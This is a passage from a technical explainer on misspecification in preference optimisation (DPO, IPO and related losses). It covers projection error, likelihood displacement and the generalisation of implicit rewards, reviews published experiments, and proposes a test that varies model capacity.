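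None of these would prevent the reversal in the three-response example. If raters prefer one response to another with probability $p$, the pair contributes $p f(z)+(1-p)f(-z)$ to the expected loss. The slope of this term at the reference policy, where $z = 0$, is $(2p-1)f'(0)$. Changing $f$ rescales the slopes for all pairs by the same factor, so the first step away from the reference policy has the same direction for every loss. In a model with one parameter and a convex loss, the minimum must also lie in that direction. DPO, IPO and the exponential loss therefore all start to favour A over B at the same A–C weight of 3.65. IPO did less damage than DPO in the test above only because it moved the policy less.

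Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, argue for the squared loss because of its curvature. Their main theorem bounds the distance between the trained policy $\pi$ and the best policy for the chosen loss, which they also write as $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}.$$

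Here ε is the policy's expected loss minus the minimum, $c$ measures the curvature of the loss, $C$ measures how well the data cover the responses of $\pi^*$, and $R$ is the largest difference in log-ratios that the class allows. If the loss is flat, a policy can be far from the best one but have almost the same loss. For the squared loss, $c$ is ½ at any $R$. The second derivative of the logistic loss is 0.25 at a difference of 0, but 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. The factor $e^R$ appears for both losses, however, and is about 22,000 at $R=10$.

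On a summarisation benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss beat the logistic loss, and that leaving the reference policy out of the loss made results slightly but consistently worse. Both findings come from finite training runs, where a loss with more curvature can help whether or not the model class contains the target policy.

The theorem assumes that the class contains one policy that minimises the loss on every pair separately. Which policy that is depends on the loss. For the squared loss, such a policy exists only if the probability of preferring a response rises linearly with the reward difference. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this linear model is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model.

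Changing the loss can therefore create misspecification where there was none. Suppose the policy can take any form and the rewards are again 1, 2 and 0. DPO recovers them exactly, whatever the pair weights. Under the squared loss, the target reward differences are proportional to $2p-1$, which is 0.46 for both B over A and A over C, and 0.76 for B over C. The first two differences should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.92, so no policy can match all three and the result depends on the pair weights.

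IPO's squared loss differs from the log loss both in how it penalises errors and in the relation it assumes between rewards and choices. *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch (Offline) Reinforcement Learning* (2024) isolates the first difference in a related problem, where a model predicts costs between 0 and 1. The true average minimises both losses in that problem, so they give the same result when the model can represent any function and differ only when the model class is restricted. The log loss has the advantage there because it makes better use of cases where the best achievable cost is small.

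### Learning how choices depend on rewards

If raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, a developer can try to learn how their choices depend on rewards. Suppose raters click at random in a fifth of comparisons. A true reward difference of 1 then produces the same preference rate as a difference of 0.78 would under the Bradley-Terry model, and a true difference of 4 produces the same rate as 2.05 would. DPO would understate both differences, especially the larger one.

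*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* replaces the logistic function with an unknown increasing function, called the link. It assumes that the policy class contains the target. Each pair's true reward difference is then proportional to the difference in log-ratios for some policy in the class, and raters' choices depend on the pair only through that difference in log-ratios. Economists call this a single-index model.

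The paper gives three ways to fit it:

- **Profiling** finds the increasing curve that best explains the labels for each candidate policy, and then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. It converges to the target, but without a guaranteed rate, and the loss can be too rough to optimise easily.
- **Orthogonalising** estimates the win rate at each value of the index by smoothing over nearby comparisons. Near the target, a small error in this curve has only a second-order effect on the policy.
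- **Ranking** chooses the policy whose index best separates the comparisons that the first response won from those that it lost.

None of these methods can learn the scale of the rewards, because a steeper link and larger rewards produce the same choices. The developer must therefore decide separately how far the policy may move from the reference. The methods can still learn the relative sizes of the reward differences if a prompt has at least three sufficiently varied responses. The reward difference between the first and third responses must equal the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third, and only a change of scale preserves all such sums. In tests on synthetic data and on Qwen3 models trained with UltraFeedback, the methods were robust to a wrong link, as the theory predicts.

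A free link doesn't make up for a policy class that is too small. The three-response model doesn't meet the conditions of the convergence theorem, but we can still apply profiling to it. With 1 : 10 : 1 weights, the best increasing curve gives an average loss of 0.653 when θ is positive and 0.684 when θ is negative. Profiling therefore gives a positive θ, which makes A the most likely response and B the least, as DPO does.

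The method also assumes that the same link applies to every rater and prompt, so it doesn't cover raters who find some pairs easier to judge than others. It can't fit a cycle of majority preferences either, because under any increasing link the response with the higher reward wins most of the time.

### Adding a second preference model

The robust RLHF method of Ye and colleagues, which reduces the variance of the estimate, uses a second preference model $g$ in addition to the one being trained. In outline, it minimises

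$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell_\theta(i,t_i)-\mathbb{E}_{t\sim g}\,\ell_\theta(i,t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{j\sim\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim g}\,\ell_\theta(j,t),$$

where $\ell_\theta(i,t)$ is the loss on pair $i$ with label $t$, and ν is the distribution of pairs, computed from the reference policy. The subtracted term is the loss that $g$ predicts for the pairs in the sample, and the last term is the loss that it predicts over all pairs. If ν is the distribution that the data came from, the two cancel on average even when $g$ is wrong, so the method doesn't remove projection error. On Anthropic's HH dataset, the method's responses won 77–81% of comparisons with those of baseline methods, which is possible if variance was the main problem there.

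The same formula can move the limit if the developer chooses a different ν. When $g$ is accurate, the bracketed terms average to zero for every pair, which leaves the expected loss with pair weights ν. If ν weights all pairs equally, training on the 1 : 10 : 1 data would then converge to $a=-0.43$ instead of 0.40. This has the same effect as reweighting, without the extreme weights. But it needs a second model that predicts preferences accurately on pairs that raters seldom compared, so that model must itself be well specified.

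An estimator is doubly robust if it still converges to the right answer when one of two components is wrong. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to RLHF and lists a wrong preference model among the misspecifications that affect existing algorithms. This protects against errors in components such as $g$ and ν, but not against a policy class that is too small.

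### Enlarging the model class

The most direct remedy for projection error is to train more parameters. In the three-response example, adding a second parameter for C alone removes the error but makes the estimate less precise. With 12,000 comparisons in the ratio 1 : 10 : 1, the standard error of A's reward minus B's rises from 0.036 to 0.058. The extra parameter is still well worth adding, because the estimate now centres on the true value of −1 instead of +0.80.

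This trade is easy because the added parameter corrects a large error. In a network, a developer usually doesn't know which parameters are missing, and many added parameters will only increase variance. Agarwal and colleagues note that ε in their bound typically grows like $\sqrt{d_\Pi/n}$, where $d_\Pi$ measures the complexity of the policy class, so a class that is twice as complex needs twice as many comparisons for the same ε. When Gopalan and colleagues trained a larger share of each network's blocks, accuracy generally improved, but with diminishing returns beyond 75%.

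The policy class also depends on how training is set up. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping, and penalties that keep the policy near an earlier one, as restrictions on the class. A developer who unfreezes more layers but still stops after a few hundred steps may therefore gain little. Training for longer lets the policy move further from its starting point, but also lets it fit noise in the labels.

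A larger class doesn't help if no single reward fits the preferences, because richer features then turn embedding loss into agreement cost. A larger class also doesn't determine how the policy treats responses that nobody compared. In the three-response example, raters compared every pair at least a thousand times, so there was plenty of data to fit the second parameter. In a language model, new parameters may mostly affect responses that appear in no comparison, and the preference data can't show whether the larger class has helped on those responses.

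## Signs of projection error in language models

In the three-response example we know both the target and every policy in the class, so we can tell that the failures come from the class. For a real language model we usually know neither, and other problems can produce similar failures.

### What projection error would look like

Projection error raises the lowest loss a model can reach. As comparisons accumulate, a model can memorise less of the noise in its training labels, so the loss on training pairs rises while the loss on new pairs falls. Both approach the lowest expected loss in the class. If the class is too small, that loss is higher than rater disagreement alone can explain. In the three-response example with pair weights of 1 : 10 : 1, DPO's loss cannot fall below 0.669 per comparison. A second parameter for C would lower this minimum to 0.564, all of which comes from rater disagreement.

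The result should also depend on how the pairs are weighted, even when every pair has many labels. With few labels, changing the weights can change the result just by giving more influence to different label noise.

Finally, the policy may reverse preferences on pairs that raters compared often. In the example, 1,000 of the 12,000 comparisons are between A and B, yet DPO ranks those two in the wrong order. A test for such reversals should use implicit rewards, so that it doesn't count rankings that the policy inherits from the reference policy.

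The table lists what should happen to a failure under four changes, depending on its cause.

| Cause | More comparisons | Longer training | More trainable parameters | New pair weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy class too small | Remains | Remains | Shrinks | Changes |
| No single reward fits | Remains | Remains | Remains once each response has its own score | Changes |
| Limited data | Shrinks | Remains or grows | Often grows | Changes unpredictably |
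| Slow optimisation | Remains | Shrinks | Varies | Varies |
| Target inherits the reference policy's ranking | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

### Low ranking accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, four such models scored 40–42%, or 53–54% when adjusted for response length.

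The accuracy that the target policy would have can be calculated from the reference policy's probabilities and the share of raters who preferred each response. The models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of it.

This calculation probably sets the standard too high. It treats a preference as almost certain when all the raters of a pair agree. But if each of four raters has an 80% chance of preferring a response, all four will choose it 41% of the time. In those cases the calculation uses a reward difference much larger than the true one, so it overestimates how many rankings the target would correct.

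Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and followed individual training pairs. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit.

That late improvement is evidence against projection error on the training pairs, since the networks could express many of the correct rankings but had not yet learned them when a developer would normally stop training. It doesn't show that the model class contains the intended policy, because HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, and a model that fits every label also fits the raters' mistakes.

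Higher ranking accuracy is not always an improvement either. In the same experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

### The pull of the reference policy

Some wrong rankings are correct behaviour by the standard of the training objective. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as likely as the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy ranks the pair correctly only when its DPO loss on that label is at most

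$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

Every preference pair starts with a DPO loss of 0.693. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability $c$ higher than the preferred one, the loss must fall below a threshold before the trained model ranks the preferred response higher. With β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.489 if the rejected response was 100 times as likely ($c \approx 4.6$), 0.127 if $c = 20$, and 0.007 if $c = 50$. Long responses can easily produce values of $c$ this large. If the preferred response has 20 extra tokens and each lowers its log-probability by 1, $c$ is already 20.

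The target policy's loss is often too high to correct the ranking. When 88% of raters prefer a response, the reward difference is 2 and the target's loss on the majority label is 0.127, so the target corrects the ranking only if $c$ is below 20. Yang and colleagues pointed out this effect. A bigger network would only reproduce the wrong ranking more accurately.

Yang and colleagues describe a region of policies that favour the preferred response more than the reference policy does but still make it less likely than the rejected one. They argue that DPO can get trapped there because its gradients fade. With β = 0.1 and $c = 20$, the gradient weight on a majority label falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when the two responses are equally likely. That drop would slow training considerably, but minority labels push the policy in the opposite direction. If 88% of raters choose the preferred response,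 the two effects balance when the responses are equally likely, and the policy stops there because it has reached the target for that pair.

The proposed remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds constraints to the RLHF objective that push the policy to rank the preferred response above the rejected one. This changes the target, so any success is not evidence that the original policy class was too small. A smaller β or a better reference policy would also correct these rankings.

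The reference policy cannot explain all of the shortfall that Chen and colleagues measured, because their calculation of the ideal accuracy already accounts for its effect. But the calculation overstates some preferences, so it may underestimate that effect.

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives a more recent result that does involve the model class. It proves that a network can come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss in its class and still rank a pair wrongly. The proof uses two near-synonyms that every model in the class scores almost equally, although raters always prefer the second. If no model can separate the scores by more than 0.01, the lowest possible loss is 0.688. A model that scores them equally has a loss of 0.693 and, under the paper's rule for ties, picks the wrong one.

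This is misspecification, because the class cannot express certainty about which of the two responses is preferred. It matters little if raters are also nearly indifferent between near-synonyms, as they often will be. The abstract's stronger claim is that ranking error can stay high as the loss falls to zero. For the logistic loss, this can hold only if "loss" means the excess over the best loss in the class. A model that gives the rejected response the higher implicit reward has a loss above 0.693 on that pair, so an average loss of 0.069 allows at most 10% of pairs to be wrong.

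### Likelihood displacement

During DPO, the preferred and rejected responses can both become less likely while the gap between them grows. Earlier work had partly attributed this to limited model capacity. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it likelihood displacement and showed that it occurs even with one prompt and single-token responses, where capacity should hardly matter.

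"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports an experiment in which models were asked whether they agreed with a statement and trained to prefer one answer over another. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten prompts, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but most of it went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

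Suppose, for example, that a model represents the prompt as a vector of two numbers, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. The token vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.5, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". If DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never" and changes only the prompt's vector, it moves that vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, −1). Adding (0.5, −1) to the prompt's vector lowers the logit of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1.75, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5.

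| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 0.3% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 24.8% | 0.01% | 75.2% |

"No" gains steadily on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. Raters compared only "No" with "Never", so the loss contains no information about "Yes", and the change in its probability depends on the geometry of the token vectors. The model class does not cause the problem, since two numbers are enough to give the three tokens any set of positive probabilities. If raters had also compared "Yes" with "No", the minimum of the expected loss would fix all three probabilities.

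For longer responses, Razin and colleagues propose a similarity score, CHES, computed from the model's hidden vectors. Let $h^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and $h^-$ the sum over the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h^+,h^-\rangle-\|h^+\|^2.$$

The theory behind the score treats hidden vectors as freely adjustable, so it doesn't rely on the network being restricted. In a test of the score, models trained on higher-scoring groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs lost more probability on the preferred responses. The number of edits separating the two responses in a pair predicted little of this loss.

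Displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts even when it is trained to prefer refusals. In another experiment, two responses were sampled for each unsafe prompt, and the model was trained to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so the model learned to prefer one refusal to another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

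Removing pairs sets their weights to zero, which would also change the result under misspecification. A simple check would be to compute the filtered model's loss on the full dataset. If it were no higher than the loss of the model trained on all pairs, fitting the original data would not have required the policy to comply with unsafe prompts. So far, gradient dynamics and missing comparisons explain displacement well, and the single-token experiments show that displacement can occur without a small policy class.

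Gopalan and colleagues say their example differs from this work because it concerns the minimum of the loss, not the steps towards it. With 1 : 10 : 1 weights, B and C both become less likely than under the reference policy, so a small model class can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair. But in their example the gap between B and C also moves the wrong way, which makes the two causes easier to tell apart.

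### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar responses

A DPO policy can serve as a reward model through its implicit reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with the explicit reward models used in two-stage RLHF. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on one preference dataset at a time, then tested them on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

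Explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on the original dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments, but the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% on the other datasets. Across all the shifts tested, the implicit model was 3% less accurate than the explicit one on average and 7% less at worst. The explicit rewards also led to a better policy. After two more rounds of DPO on new data labelled by each type of reward, Gemma 2B won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 using the explicit rewards and 11.1% using the implicit ones.

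The explicit and implicit rewards are similarly accurate on familiar data, which is hard to reconcile with an error floor that affects only the implicit reward. A small model class could still fit the original dataset well and others badly, as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve. The training settings also differed, since the explicit models made one pass through the data and DPO made two.

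Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a more specific cause. They wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked perfectly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

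A score of 2% means the implicit rewards almost always ranked the paraphrases backwards. DPO raises the probability of particular tokens, partly by lowering the probability of other tokens that would fit in the same place. A paraphrase of a preferred response can therefore lose reward, and a paraphrase of a rejected one can gain it. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the response, which is similar for different wordings of the same idea.

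Razin and colleagues prove a simple version of this, in which responses are single tokens and DPO trains only the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. Training on a comparison changes only the rows of the two tokens compared, so two tokens that appear in no comparison keep the same relative probability however long training lasts. The implicit reward therefore ranks them correctly only half the time. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if its internal representations are good. Each unseen token has its own row that further comparisons could adjust, so the implicit model's failure isn't due to its model class.

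They then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets and averaged the results.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs, same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
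| RewardMATH | Other mathematics data | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

If the implicit model's class were simply smaller, we would not expect it to win by 10 points on mathematics and code after training on chat. Reliance on particular tokens better explains its losses on reworded responses, although it doesn't explain that win. This reliance also helps reconcile the two sets of experiments, because most of the unfamiliar datasets that Lin and colleagues used were still general chat, where the content may be familiar even though the wording is new.

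The cause of the 10.6-point gap on new UltraFeedback pairs is harder to identify. Razin and colleagues regard the new pairs as a mild change of wording, which is plausible, but projection error could also contribute. The accuracies alone don't show how much of the gap would remain with more data.

They rule out some other explanations. Neither training explicit models on the representations of every token nor removing the reference policy from the implicit reward explained the gap. The fact that good responses are harder to generate than to recognise did not explain it either. To test this, they trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, even though the policy never produced a correct cycle.

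This is possible because an implicit reward measures a change in probability. With β = 0.1, correct answers can have a reward advantage of 1 if their total probability grows by a factor of at most about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct cycle once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy's implicit reward can reliably identify correct cycles even though the policy almost never writes one. The generation-verification gap that Swamy and colleagues propose might still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, but it does not explain why explicit rewards are more accurate than implicit ones.

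### Experiments that vary capacity

Researchers have shown that a small policy class causes reversed preferences and lost reward in constructed examples, such as the three-response model. None of the language-model experiments above establishes the same cause. Displacement and the failure on paraphrases have other well-supported explanations, while low ranking accuracy and the gap on new chat data are only partly explained.

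A direct test of projection error has to vary capacity and keep everything else fixed. Gopalan and colleagues come close by unfreezing different shares of a network while keeping the data, training budget and optimiser settings the same. But they report accuracy on new pairs and not the training loss, so the improvement with capacity could come from faster learning. AuxDPO's advantage in the smallest settings and Shi and colleagues' results from half-frozen networks are also open to other explanations.

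Accuracy on new pairs can fall as capacity grows. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), a text-embedding model trained with a Bradley-Terry loss on 750 examples had an average accuracy of 67.6% with adapters of rank 4, 68.7% at rank 16 and 63.8% at rank 64. Projection error cannot explain the fall, because a higher rank only enlarges the class. The paper attributes the fall to the small dataset. The optimiser may also have contributed, because the scaling gave high ranks larger first updates, as in the Gemma-2-9B experiment.

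*Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) measures the DPO loss on a development set, which is closer to what the theory describes. Placing adapters in a selected block of layers gave a higher loss than placing them in all layers, by 0.0028 for a Qwen model and 0.0036 for a Llama model. Projection error would produce differences in this direction, but these are small, both 95% intervals include zero, and each setting had three random seeds. Using the middle layers lowered the loss by 0.0086 and 0.0057 relative to an alternative with equal capacity, so the placement of parameters may matter at least as much as their number.

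### An experiment that would decide

The experiment needs preferences with known true probabilities and a case where the model class certainly contains the target policy. Using a model to label the preferences makes both possible. A researcher could train a "teacher" by adding a rank-4 adapter to the last block of a 1-billion-parameter model, then treat the teacher's implicit reward as the true reward. This makes the teacher the target policy. Any student with an adapter of rank 4 or more in the same place can match it exactly, but students of rank 1 or 2 probably cannot.

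Students would start from the reference policy and learn from the teacher's exact preference probabilities instead of sampled labels. This removes label noise, and the lowest possible loss is known for every pair. A rank-1 adapter of this kind has about 13,000 parameters, so 100,000 pairs would be far too many for it to memorise, and labelling a million would still take little compute.

The researcher would separately vary the adapter's rank, the number of pairs, and the pair weights. To vary the weights, the researcher could give ten times the weight to pairs whose two responses differ greatly in length, without changing the pairs or their labels. Each larger adapter should also have a run that starts from the smaller adapter's solution, so that a bad starting point can't explain a failure to improve.

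In this control condition, students of rank 4 and above should reach the known minimum whatever the weights. If they don't, the optimiser is the cause, and the experiment needs longer runs or better settings. Students of rank 1 should stop above the minimum, and the new weights should change the policy they reach.

The real test would replace the teacher's rewards with those of a large, separately trained reward model, and add students with all their parameters trainable. Projection error would be the best explanation if the excess loss on new prompts levelled off as pairs were added, fell with capacity, and changed with the weighting of the pairs. The implicit reward should also favour the worse response on some frequently compared kinds of pair. If the excess loss kept falling towards zero as pairs were added, limited data would be the better explanation. If the implicit rewards were right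 but the policy still favoured worse responses, the cause would be the reference policy.

Repeating the test with human preferences would be more expensive, because measuring how much raters disagree takes more than one label per pair. Even with 50 raters per pair, the measured share would have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. But the researcher could collect labels for a few thousand pairs this way and check whether any excess loss remains when all the weights are trainable. It would remain if no single reward fits the raters.
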